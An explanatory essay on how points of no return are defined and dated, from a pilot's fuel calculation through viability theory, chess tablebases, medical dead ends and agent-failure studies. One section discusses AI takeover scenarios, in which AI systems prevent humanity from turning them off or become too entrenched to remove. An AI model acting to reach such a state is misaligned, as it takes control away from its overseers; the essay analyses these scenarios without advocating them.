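# Why points of no return are usually identified only in hindsight

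## What a point of no return is and what must be specified to date one

A point of no return is the moment after which a given actor can no longer prevent a given outcome. Pilots use the phrase literally, for the place on a route beyond which an aircraft lacks the fuel to fly home. Historians, climate scientists and writers on artificial intelligence use it for wars, collapsing states, melting ice sheets and machines that people can no longer switch off. A pilot can calculate the point before take-off. In most other cases, people date it after they know how events ended, and they disagree about the date. This section starts with the flying case because it has most of the ingredients of the harder cases but is simple enough to calculate.

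### The calculation in aviation

According to *Point of No Return (PNR)*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, an aircraft past this point can no longer get back to the airfield it took off from and must land somewhere else. Three quantities determine the point: the number of hours the fuel will last (the endurance, E), the ground speed on the way out (O), and the ground speed on the way home (H). Ground speed is speed over the surface of the earth, so it already includes the effect of wind.

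After t hours the aircraft has covered a distance of O × t, and flying that distance back takes (O × t) / H hours. The crew has just enough fuel when the time out and the time home add up to the endurance:

t + (O × t) / H = E

Multiplying through by H and solving for t gives

t = E × H / (O + H)

which is the formula that Aerofile's *Point of No Return (PNR)* (2009), a post on a flying blog, gives to pilots. Take an aircraft with 10 hours of fuel that makes 500 knots outbound and 400 knots home. Its point of no return lies at 10 × 400 / 900 hours, or 4 hours 27 minutes. At that moment it is 2,222 nautical miles out, and the flight home will use the remaining 5 hours 33 minutes. Multiplying the time by the outbound speed gives the point as a distance, the form that the pilots' reference site Code7700 uses.

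The same aircraft has a different point of no return as soon as one of the inputs changes:

| Conditions | Time to the point | Distance out (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 h fuel, 500 knots out, 400 home | 4 h 27 min | 2,222 |
| No wind: 450 knots both ways | 5 h 00 min | 2,250 |
| Wind reversed: 400 out, 500 home | 5 h 33 min | 2,222 |
| One hour of fuel held in reserve, 500 out, 400 home | 4 h 00 min | 2,000 |
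| 10 h fuel, 500 out, stronger wind on the way back: 350 home | 4 h 07 min | 2,059 |

Reversing the wind changes the time at which the aircraft reaches the point of no return by more than an hour, but doesn't change the distance to it. For an aircraft with endurance E and airspeed V in a steady wind w along the route, that distance is E × (V² − w²) / 2V, so wind in either direction shortens it.

The row with the reserve shows a different kind of change, a change in how the point is defined. Aerofile calculates the point of no return from the full endurance and treats the version with reserves deducted as a separate "point of safe return". SKYbrary deducts a minimum reserve before calculating the point of no return. For the same flight the two methods give times 27 minutes apart. Both are correct, since the later time is the last at which the aircraft could physically get home and the earlier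 is the last at which it could do so with a margin the operator accepts. SKYbrary adds that planners may also assume an engine failure or a loss of cabin pressure after the aircraft turns round, either of which makes the point earlier still.

The formula does not include the planned destination. In the forum thread *Clarify safe endurance*, the flying instructor Bob Tait told a learner to forget about the original trip, since only the fuel in the tanks matters and the point could even lie beyond the destination. On a route of 1,800 miles, the example aircraft would land before reaching its point of no return.

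An airfield along the route has its own boundary, the furthest point from which the aircraft can still divert there with safe reserves, which SKYbrary's *Last Point of Diversion (LPD)* treats separately. A crew that can no longer turn back may still be able to divert. British rules tie the calculation of a point of no return to the lack of alternatives. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA's) *AMC7 CAT.OP.MPA.182 Fuel or energy scheme* tells jet operators to treat a destination as "isolated" if flying from there to the nearest adequate alternative, final reserve included, would take more than two hours' worth of cruising fuel. For such a destination, the operator's flight-planning system should compute a point of no return and the flight plan should state it. The CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.105 Specification of isolated aerodromes* explains that if the aircraft carries enough fuel to reach an alternative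 airport anyway, the operator need not treat the destination as isolated, so the requirement no longer applies.

### Three dates, and some neighbouring terms

Suppose the wind over the return route strengthens from 50 to 100 knots while the example aircraft is flying out, and the crew gets no report of the change. The speed home has dropped to 350 knots, so the real point of no return is at 4 hours 7 minutes, but it is still 4 hours 27 minutes in the flight plan. If the crew turns back at the planned time, the fuel will run out ten hours into the flight, about 280 miles short of home.

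This flight has three separate dates. The crossing, when the last option disappears, comes at 4 hours 7 minutes. Recognition comes when somebody has good grounds for believing that the option has gone, perhaps half an hour later, when the crew sees how slowly the aircraft is flying back. The visible harm comes at ten hours. For nearly six hours after the crossing, the engines run and the instruments read normally. Recognition can come at any point during that time. It can also come after the harm, when investigators recover the wind data and redo the calculation, and in history it usually does.

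People often use "point of no return" interchangeably with "tipping point", "turning point" and "irreversible event", and so get its date wrong. Those three terms describe what happens to something, whereas a point of no return concerns what somebody could still have done about it. A tipping point is a threshold past which a system moves to a new state by its own dynamics. A clear lake that takes in too much fertiliser can turn murky and stay murky after the inflow returns to its old level, but its managers may still be able to clear it by cutting the inflow much further or removing fish. A turning point is a change in the direction of events, such as the month in which a company's sales begin to fall. The company's managers may still have plenty of remedies that month, or they may have signed away the last one a year before. An irreversible event is one that nobody can undo, such as the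 demolition of a house. Neighbours who wanted to save the house ran out of options earlier, when the deadline for appeals passed.

### Why an untried option leaves nothing to observe

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. "If the crew had turned back at four hours, it would have got home" is a counterfactual about a crew that flew on. Nobody observed that return flight, but people can still trust the statement because it rests on fuel consumption and speeds that engineers and pilots have measured on many other flights. The formula summarizes those measurements.

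A war or the fall of a government happens once, and there is no set of closely similar cases to compare it with. If a minister had an option in June and did not use it, the records may show that the minister considered it and what others thought of it, but they cannot show what would have resulted. The outcome does not settle the question either, because it would have been the same if nobody could have prevented it or if somebody could have and did not.

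Dating a point of no return also requires the counterfactual claims that at least one option would have worked up to that date and that none would have worked afterward. The second claim is much harder to establish. A single workable option is enough to prove the first, but the second covers every option, including those nobody thought of. One late success would refute it, while a late failure rules out only the option that failed. If people stop trying because they believe it is too late, they produce no evidence that could correct them if they are wrong.

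### What a dated claim has to name

For a working definition, then: a point of no return is the last moment at which a named actor still had an available option that would have prevented a named outcome with a stated probability. Written more formally, it is

the latest time t at which some option u, available to the actor at t, satisfies P(no outcome before T, if the actor takes u at t) ≥ p

Anyone who gives a date for a point of no return must specify five things: the actor, the outcome, the standard for calling an option available, the probability threshold p, and the time limit T. Most published claims specify only one or two of these.

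Suppose a bank fails in December. Its managers could have saved it by raising capital in March, but by April investors would no longer buy the shares. The central bank could have saved it with an emergency loan as late as November. Both dates are correct points of no return for the same failure, March for the managers and November for the central bank. If the outcome being dated is depositors losing their money rather than the bank closing, the date may be even later, since the government could guarantee deposits after the closure.

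An option might count as "available" if it is physically possible, or only if the actor also knows about it, or only if it is politically feasible as well. Each added condition can only remove options, so a stricter standard gives the same date or an earlier one. For example, an emergency loan that the law forbids in November is physically possible but politically out of reach. Two historians who agree on every fact will date the point of no return differently if only one of them counts the loan as available.

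The date also depends on the threshold. Suppose the chance of a successful rescue falls steadily from 90% to 10% over eight years. With a threshold of 80%, the point of no return comes after one year, with 50% after four, and with 20% after seven. The decline itself gives no reason to choose one threshold over another. The time limit is needed because delaying a failure looks the same as preventing it for a while. A loan that keeps the bank from failing in December may only delay the failure until January.

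A point of no return is the *last* moment at which an option existed, and options can come back. The wind may drop, the law may change, or somebody may discover a new remedy. A person who declares in April that the managers have passed their point of no return is therefore forecasting that no workable option will open between April and the time limit. Some of the uncertainty about such dates exists because the later months have not happened yet.

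### The dispute over Kokotajlo's date

An exchange about AI shows what happens when a claim leaves some of these things open. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, told people planning careers in AI safety to worry about the day when those trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly, rather than the day when AI systems take political control. They might lose that ability years before the takeover, while the systems still look harmless or remain in a laboratory. Kokotajlo cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who had also separated the crossing from the visible harm. Ord had said that people should focus on when they can do something about a catastrophe rather than when it happens, and gave climate change as a case where the effects lag far behind.

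When the forum LessWrong reviewed its posts from 2020, a critic commenting on Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* agreed that the time to intervene comes before the disaster. But the critic objected that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a feature of the world rather than of someone's plan for acting on it. The concept, the critic wrote, "only makes sense relative to a class of interventions". The critic gave the example of a falling one-kilogram ball. Nobody can say when it becomes impossible to stop the ball from hitting the ground without knowing what is available to stop it.

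The critic's example is a net that can hold a limited amount of force, but the limit should be on momentum, which is mass times velocity. Gravity pulls on a one-kilogram ball with the same force, 9.8 newtons, throughout the fall, so a limit on that force would never produce a date. The ball's momentum grows as it falls, reaching 9.8 × t kilogram-metres per second t seconds after it is dropped from rest. If the net can stop a momentum of up to X, the point of no return comes at X / 9.8 seconds, which is the figure the critic gave. A net with a limit of 19.6 has to catch the ball within two seconds. With a limit of 49, the deadline is five seconds, but a ball dropped from a 50-metre tower lands after 3.2 seconds, so that net can catch it anywhere on the way down.

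Nobody can use the date to decide how strong a net to buy, because the date depends on the net. Similarly, if the career planners ask how much time is left in order to choose what to work on, part of the answer depends on what they choose. Another participant gave an extreme case. By the loosest standard, there is hardly any point of no return, because people could always sit down at a computer and type in the code of a safe superintelligence. That is physically possible but useless, since nobody knows what to type, and it is a good reason to state which standard a date relies on.

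Kokotajlo agreed with most of this but denied having made the mistake. The post had defined the date relative to a "we", a group of people whose influence over the future might shrink drastically. This answers the charge that the date isn't tied to any actor. It is a weaker answer on interventions, because the group could have many or few available, and the post did not say which ones counted. Kokotajlo later defined the outcome more precisely, adding a note that separates points of no return caused by AI from those that a nuclear war or a pandemic might cause.

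The critic also had a more fundamental objection, that influence over something as large as the future of AI is probably lost gradually, so no single event marks when it all went wrong. Some of the chance was lost when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem. On a pessimistic view, most of the loss has already happened. Kokotajlo had mentioned gradual loss near the end of the post, but the critic thought it should have been the main picture, with the single date as a rough approximation.

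Kokotajlo's answer was that the definition excludes this by design. It measures loss against the influence the group has now, so however much the group has already lost, the point of no return is the day when it loses most of what remains. That makes sense for somebody choosing a career, because past losses cannot change what to do next. But if influence halves every ten years, 90 per cent of whatever remains will be gone in about 33 years. Anyone who keeps measuring from the present will therefore always find the point of no return 33 years ahead, even as the influence dwindles to almost nothing. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, and it can be either the influence the group had in a stated year or a stated chance of success. Anybody looking back needs one, because the date can never lie in the past if loss is always measured from the present.

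The critic is right that a gradual decline contains no natural date, but the objection is weaker than it looks against someone who states a threshold. Doctors use a cutoff to define high blood pressure, although blood pressure has no natural break either. A cutoff is useful as long as everyone knows what it is and remembers that people chose it.

### When people could act but will not

More recent definitions have the same gaps. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the point of no return at the moment when people would no longer have any "plausible chance" of stopping an AI if it set out to wipe them out. This definition specifies an actor and an outcome but no time limit, and "plausible" could mean one chance in three or one in a hundred. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this point arrives within 3 years of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work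 jobs, a 50% chance within 10 years and a 75% chance within 50 years. Some of that spread is uncertainty about the technology and some may come from the word "plausible", but a reader cannot tell how much.

The "if" in the definition means that humanity could cross the point without being eliminated. Given current safety efforts, Alexander sees a 20% chance that the first AIs past this point will want to eliminate the human population. If they don't, there might be nothing to prompt anyone to look for the date.

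Alexander also allows two ways of crossing the point: an AI becomes able to eliminate humanity at once, or AI controls so much of the government and the economy that humans can no longer coordinate to change course. Gabriel Alfour, in *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025), treats these as separate points. At the hard point of no return, AI systems can prevent humanity from turning them off. At the soft one, people could in theory turn them off but will not, because economies, armed forces and even love affairs depend on them and too little political will remains. Alfour considers the soft point about as irrecoverable as the hard one and quite likely to come first.

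An action counts as "available" under the hard point if it is physically possible, and under the soft point only if it is also politically feasible. If the actor, outcome and threshold stay the same, the soft point cannot come later than the hard one, because a government cannot feasibly do what is impossible. That part of Alfour's view is close to a matter of logic, but the claim that the soft point is just as final is about politics and needs evidence.

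A commenter objected that political will may be absent now, appear later and vanish again, and asked how its absence could then be a point of *no return*. For example, a Chinese leader might conclude that superintelligence has to be stopped and commit the state to that policy, or voters who have lost their jobs to AI might elect a government hostile to it. Alfour conceded that the essay had put the matter badly. In the corrected version, the soft point is the moment when everything has become so captive that no independent will to govern remains, rather than a moment when nobody wants to regulate AI.

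The correction answers the objection by making the claim much stronger, and therefore much harder to support. It also leaves unclear who the actor is. A pilot who has enough fuel to turn back but prefers to fly on has not passed a point of no return. If the actor is humanity as a whole, an unwillingness to switch the machines off looks like the pilot's preference, because humanity still has the option and is choosing, perhaps terribly, not to use it. If the actor is a single government, the unwillingness of all the others is an external constraint, and that government may have run out of options. The soft point therefore makes most sense as a date for particular governments or movements.

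Alfour believes that some of these dates have already passed. In Alfour's view, it was once conceivable that one G20 country would make a ban on superintelligence its own priority, or that one Western country would lead a collective fight against the large technology companies, but neither is conceivable now. The commenter, looking at the same governments at the same time, found both still quite conceivable. A serious attempt by one such country would be strong evidence for the commenter's view. If none had tried by 2035, it would still be unclear whether one could have.

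## Calculating the boundary when the system is known

Pilots can calculate their point of no return because engineers have measured how an aircraft burns fuel and covers ground. The same kind of calculation works for any system understood in that much detail. The general theory, viability theory, is largely the work of the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. It takes into account everything that could still happen and works backwards from the harm.

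### States, controls and the kernel

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determine what it can do next. For a car heading towards a wall, these are its speed and its distance from the wall. A control is whatever the actor can set at each moment, such as the pressure on the brake. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes, given the current state and control. In continuous time, *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) writes this rule as x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state, u the control and x′ the rate at which the state changes. The safe set contains the states that the person doing the calculation chooses to count as acceptable.

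The reachable set is the set of states the system can reach from its present state with the controls it has. Two other sets matter for dating a point of no return. The viability kernel is the part of the safe set from which at least one course of action keeps the system safe indefinitely. The capture basin of a target is the set of states from which the system can still reach that target in finite time. For an aircraft in flight, the relevant set is the capture basin of its home airfield, because its fuel will run out whatever the crew does. The aircraft passes the point of no return when it leaves that basin.

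A state can be safe without being in the kernel. For example, a car heading for a wall one metre away at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. A system crosses its point of no return when it leaves the kernel, and it may stay in the safe set for some time afterwards.

Once outside the kernel, the system cannot return without suffering the harm first. If a safe state outside the kernel had a control leading back into it, the actor could use that control and then stay safe forever, so the state would already be in the kernel. This removes the concern, raised in the previous section, that lost options can return, but only if the model includes every way they could.

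Aubin's 1999 lecture notes, *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, distinguish viability from invariance. A set is viable if at least one path from each of its states stays inside, and invariant if all paths do. Inside an invariant set the actor cannot cause the harm, and outside the kernel the actor cannot prevent it, so the actor's choices affect whether it happens only in the states between.

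### Deleting states backwards

If a system has finitely many states, a short procedure finds the kernel. It starts with the safe set and deletes every state whose successors are all unsafe or already deleted. It repeats this until a round deletes nothing.

Suppose a system has five states, of which only state 5 is unsafe. From state 1, the actor can stay or move to 2. From 2, it can return to 1 or go on to 3. State 3 leads only to 4, and 4 leads only to 5.

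| Round | Deleted | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 5 is outside the safe set | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 | 4 | its only successor is 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3 | its only successor is 4, already deleted | 1, 2 |
| 3 | none | 1 can stay at 1, and 2 can return to 1 | 1, 2 |

The kernel is {1, 2}, and the last real choice is at 2, although the harm appears only at 5. An actor who moves from 2 to 3 spends two more turns in states that count as safe. Anyone who works back from the harm to find what the actor should have done differently will find no alternative at 4 or 3, and must go back three moves, to 2, to find one.

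The system can visit state 2 a hundred times and go back to state 1 each time, so state 2 is not itself a point of no return. Only the last visit counts as one, and whether a visit was the last depends on what the actor does next.

The intermediate rounds also show which states are safe for a limited time. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), a paper on sustainable fishing, describes the kernel as the limit of a shrinking sequence of sets, each containing the states from which the actor can stay safe for a given number of steps. State 3 remains after one round because the actor there can stay safe for one more move, so somebody considering only one move would call it recoverable. A deleted state is certainly lost, but a remaining state may be deleted in a later round. To show that a state will never be deleted, it is enough to find a safe loop that the actor can reach from it and keep to, such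 as staying at state 1 for ever.

The reverse procedure computes the capture basin. It starts with the target, repeatedly adds every safe state that has at least one successor in the set, and stops when no more states qualify.

### The braking car

*The region of inevitable collision* (2020), from Steven LaValle's textbook on robot motion planning, gives a simple continuous example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The vehicle has not crashed yet, but no steering or braking can prevent a collision.

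A car that brakes from speed v with constant deceleration a needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers

v² / 2a

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 900/12, or 75 metres. At half the speed it is about 19 metres, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If braking is the only option, the kernel contains every combination of speed and distance to the wall in which the distance is at least v²/2a.

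At 70 metres from the wall, the crash is already certain, though nothing looks wrong. The car is undamaged and, at its present speed, still 2.3 seconds from the wall. Even with full braking, it would hit the wall at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). The driver can still affect how bad the crash is, and each outcome has its own boundary. To keep the impact below 10 m/s, the driver must start braking fully no later than 67 metres from the wall. To avoid the crash entirely, a driver who takes one second to react must notice the wall at least 105 metres away.

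Aubin's notes include a theorem, proved by Mitio Nagumo in 1942, that describes the edge of such a set. A system can stay inside a closed set if, at every state on the edge, it can move along the edge or back inwards. On the edge of the car's kernel, only full braking does this. Further inside the kernel, the driver can also brake gently, brake late or coast for a while. These choices disappear one after another as the car approaches the edge, and past it even full braking is not enough.

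All this assumes that the deceleration is exactly 6 m/s². If it is known only to lie between 5 and 8 m/s², depending on the tyres and the road surface, the stopping distance lies between 56 and 90 metres. The car can certainly stop from beyond 90 metres and certainly can't from within 56. In the stretch between, which the car covers in just over a second, nobody can tell whether it can still stop.

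If every value from 5 to 8 is equally likely, the chance of stopping from d metres is (8 − 450/d) / 3. It is 95% at 87 metres, 50% at 69 metres and 5% at 57 metres. A car 70 metres from the wall has therefore passed its point of no return by a 95% standard but not by a 50% standard.

### Other people's moves

Unlike a wall, cyclists, winds and opponents can move unpredictably, and engineers call the unpredictable part of their motion a disturbance. The kernel then contains only the states from which the actor can stay safe under any disturbance within stated limits, so more uncertainty makes the kernel smaller. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the planning car's safe set shrinks as the region where another vehicle might appear grows.

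The boundary also depends on who moves first. Suppose a cyclist ahead is about to swerve left or right, and a car has room to pass on whichever side stays free. If the driver sees the swerve before steering, the car is still in the kernel, because the driver can steer to the free side whichever way the cyclist goes. If the driver must steer first, the car has already left the kernel, because no single choice works against both swerves. If both swerves are equally likely, a driver who steers first has a 50% chance of passing safely, which may or may not meet the threshold.

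An investigator who knows that the cyclist went left can point out that steering right would have worked. The investigator therefore places the point of no return later than it was for the driver, who had to choose without knowing which way the cyclist would go.

The difference between "some" and "every" also separates possible harm from certain harm. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines a backward reachable set as the states from which a system *can* reach a target within a time limit. If the target is a crash, almost every moving car is in this set. A crash is inevitable only if every available path leads to it. *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes* calls the set of states from which some path reaches the target a capture basin, and the set from which all paths do an absorption basin. Anyone who reports a capture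 basin as an absorption basin will date the point of no return far too early.

### Chess endgames

Chess programmers do the backward calculation by retrograde analysis, which *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) sets out as a pair of rules. The analysis starts from the positions in which the game is over. A position is won for the player to move if *some* move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if *every* move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Each round of applying the rules reaches positions one move further from the end, and positions that never qualify as won or lost are draws. A defender passes the point of no return when they leave their last position that is not lost. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of game-playing programs, reports that researchers often use retrograde analysis to solve games, that is, to find the outcome when both sides play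 perfectly. The solved games include Nine Men's Morris, Awari and checkers.

A tablebase stores the result for every chess position with a given number of pieces. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* gives the number of legal positions with seven pieces as 423,836,835,667,331. In the longest of these endings, Black is lost but can delay the first capture, which wins for White, for 1,034 half-moves, or 517 moves by each side. Tournament rules let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so under those rules Black isn't lost. The time limit changes the classification, as it did for state 3.

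The newest tables cover part of the eight-piece endings. Lichess' *Op1* describes how Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas put them online, starting in 2025. The tables include positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way. These are only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in games.

One position in these tables comes from Garry Kasparov's loss with the black pieces to Anatoly Karpov in the ninth game of their 1984 world championship match. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years for anyone to show convincingly that Black still had exactly one drawing move on move 66, the bishop to the corner square h1. The new tables confirm it. The point of no return in that game therefore cannot lie before move 66. Analysts of this famous ending had the complete record of the game throughout, but they could not establish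 this until they had software able to work it out.

"Lost" in a tablebase means lost against perfect play. Tablebases list a position from a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi as a win for White, but the game ended in a draw. Black had no move that guaranteed a draw, but still had moves that gave White a chance to make a mistake. A player who resigns because a tablebase lists the position as lost gives up the chance of a draw through the opponent's mistake.

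### Robots that can no longer avoid a collision

Roboticists call a state outside the kernel an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states - a step towards safer robots?* defines as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle, whatever path it follows. LaValle gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Every state inside the cave may be an inevitable collision state. In that case, so is any state outside from which the pilot can no longer avoid flying in.

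Moving obstacles make the set harder to find, because it depends on where they will go. *Inevitable Collision States: a Probabilistic Perspective* therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a probability based on estimates of the obstacles' paths. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* adapts an algorithm for the viability kernel to robots, but guarantees safety forever in only two special cases. For a robot with a limited field of view among unknown moving objects, *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* guarantees only that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens. This changes the outcome to be avoided from any collision to a collision while the robot is moving.

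For a vehicle, the time left before the boundary is called the time-to-react. In a review of earlier methods, *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) describes one that estimates this time by finding the first moment at which the vehicle can no longer reach any collision-free state. The method overestimates the time-to-react, so the real deadline may come sooner.

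The newest work, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026), estimates the boundary by experiment. The researchers ran a robot controller 500 times in simulation on ten household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. The controller, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. They then restored the simulation to saved moments from these runs and let the controller try again from each. They placed the point of no return at the first tested moment after which the estimated chance of recovery never rose above 10%.

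They also trained a predictor on the controller's internal activity to see whether it could warn of failures in time. With a low alarm threshold, it flagged 88% of the failures before their point of no return, but it also raised an alarm in 64% of the successful runs. With a high threshold, false alarms fell to 14% of successful runs, but the share of failures flagged in time fell to 33%. The calculated points of no return apply only to this controller, because a person with a joystick might have rescued some of the runs that it could not.

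### Dead ends in learning systems

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take in which states. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain, whatever anyone does later. A rescue state is one from which taking the right action at each step guarantees a good outcome.

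They turned the search for dead ends into an ordinary learning problem. The program receives a reward of −1 when it enters a bad final state and 0 otherwise, without discounting later events. A state's value under the best possible actions is then the negative of the lowest achievable probability of the bad outcome. A value of −0.3 means even perfect decisions leave a 30% risk, and a value of exactly −1 marks a dead end. In a small grid world where the true dead ends were known, the learned values identified them with few errors. An agent in that world can wander among dead-end squares for a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate", and it still has to choose a direction at each step.

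The researchers then applied the method to hospital records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The records contained 44 measurements every four hours and 25 possible treatments, combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. They estimated that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

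These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The test group contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If the two rates apply to the whole group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived, and the five were not in a dead end. The program also raised its strongest flag at an estimated value of −0.25, far from the −1 that defines a dead end, because that cutoff best separated the patients who died from those who lived. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating a flag as a mathematical dead end. Some recorded deaths also followed a decision to disconnect support or stop treatment. If doctors stop because they think a patient is beyond saving, those patients will look beyond saving in the records whether or not they were. A successor, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), judges states by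 the worst part of the range of estimated outcomes, which is more cautious but risks more false alarms.

A state may also be hopeless for one decision-maker but not for another. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes a dead end for one policy (a fixed way of choosing actions) from a dead end for every policy. Experiments that restart a single program can find only the first kind.

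Software agents are well suited to such experiments because researchers can save the exact state of a computer and return to it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted an AI agent that repairs software from points along each of 47 failed runs, 15,576 times in all. They placed the point of no return at the step from which they could be statistically confident that the chance of success stayed at or below 15%. The largest single drop in that chance typically came 28% of the way through the run, often while the agent was only reading files, and the point of no return followed a median of six steps later. In one run, the agent turned to the wrong part of the code at step 6. It succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts when restarted just before that step and in none when restarted just after it.

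Shen and colleagues also asked four AI models to read the complete record of each failed run and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success, and 43 of the 162 steps they marked came after the run was lost. The question was partly flawed, since it assumes that one step loses the run, and in 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success fell over several steps. But the models mostly missed where the agent lost the task even though they had the full record of what it did. They did not have the results of attempts it never made.

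Another recent study, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), had to rely on such readings. People checked and corrected an AI model's annotations of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half of the runs contained the decisive error by step 7, were beyond recovery by about step 12, and showed a visible sign of trouble by about step 16. Zhao and colleagues point out that "beyond recovery" here means only that the agent did not recover. An agent that could have recovered at step 15 but did not try would be assigned the same point of no return as one that could not have recovered.

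Shen and colleagues also tested whether restarting would have helped. For each of 30 failed runs, they found the step at which a fresh start looked better by their measurements, and gave the agent eight new attempts from scratch with only the steps left in the budget. Of these 240 attempts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had carried on. The person supervising an agent can therefore improve the odds by restarting it, even when the current attempt will probably fail.

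### Where the calculation stops working

For continuous systems, the usual approach is to lay a grid over the possible states and run the deletion procedure on the grid points. Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin (2011) explain in *Capture basin approximation using interval analysis* that the result of a standard algorithm of this kind approaches the true kernel as the grid gets finer. The computing time depends on the number of variables. With 100 values for each, three variables give a million states and six give a trillion. A computer that handles a million states per second needs one second for a single pass with three variables, more than eleven days with six, and about three million years with ten.

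Real systems reach this limit quickly. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) reports severe difficulties with a car model of only six variables. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps the calculation manageable by reducing a car and a cyclist to three numbers: the gap between them along the road, the gap across it, and how fast the gap along the road is changing. In chess, adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* puts a complete eight-piece set at more than 700 terabytes, and Lichess does not expect one in the foreseeable future.

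More computing power helps with larger systems, but it can't make up for not knowing their dynamics. One uncertain number in an otherwise exact formula created the 34-metre band in which nobody could classify the braking car. If the formula itself is wrong, the calculation still produces a sharp boundary, but in the wrong place.

The list of options also has to be complete. Suppose the car is heading for a narrow post instead of a wall, and can avoid it by moving two metres sideways. With a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², that takes 0.8 seconds, during which the car travels about 24 metres. Someone who considers only braking would put the point of no return 75 metres from the post, although the driver can still steer around it until the car is about 24 metres away.

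Even in chess, leaving out rare options produces errors. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board nearly always becomes a queen, but it may become a rook, a bishop or a knight, and occasionally only one of those three works. According to Lichess, solving the ending of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn correctly requires solving 175 eight-piece endings. Assuming that every promoted pawn becomes a queen reduces the number to eight but gives the wrong result for some positions. Programmers can include all four promotions because the rules of chess list them, but an analyst studying a government in crisis has no complete list of its options, and may find no way out only because the analysis omitted one.

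## Why crossing the boundary leaves little evidence at the time

Without reliable equations and a complete list of options, people cannot calculate a point of no return and have to infer it from what they observe. They usually observe very little at the moment of crossing. The difficulty is partly due to wishful thinking and to offices that don't share information, which better judgement and organisation could fix. Several other obstacles would remain for an observer with no biases, and one would remain even for someone who knew everything that had happened so far.

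### Descriptions that depend on later events

In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it down at once. In 1618 the Chronicler would record in perfect detail how Protestant nobles threw the emperor's officials out of a window in Prague. But the Chronicler could not write "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", since nobody could know in 1618 that the war would last thirty years. Danto called this a narrative sentence, one that describes an event by referring to a later one. "The last chance for peace passed that Tuesday" is another, because "last" refers to all the days that followed.

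*What did Danto show?*, an essay in the philosophy of science, distinguishes facts that are still unsettled from facts that people have failed to see. When a group of animals breaks away from its population, nothing yet settles whether the split will produce a new species, so biologists can identify the start of a species only much later, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out. In 1831, by contrast, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and overlooked the scored rocks and perched boulders around them. A glacier had already shaped the valley, but Darwin lacked the idea that would have made sense of the marks it left, and he published on them only in 1842.

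Somebody working against a deadline needs to know whether more research could settle a question, although the essay concludes that this matters little in practice because everybody knows that unsettled questions must wait and that new ideas may overturn old ones. More research might have shown Darwin the glacier in 1831, but no research in 1618 could have shown how long the war would last.

### A horizon that nobody can detect on the spot

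The event horizon of a black hole is a literal boundary of no return, and its definition depends on the entire future. An event lies inside the horizon if no signal sent from it, even at the speed of light, will ever get arbitrarily far away. *What Do Black Holes Teach Us About Wigner's Friend?* (2026) points out that the horizon's location today thus depends on what somebody throws into the black hole tomorrow. The extra matter adds to the gravity that today's outgoing light still has to escape.

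No instrument can find the horizon by measuring conditions nearby. According to *New theoretical approaches to black holes* (2008), a horizon can form in a region with no gravitational field at all. *Black Holes without Event Horizons* (2008) explains this with the example of an observer at the centre of a collapsing shell who sends out flashes of light.

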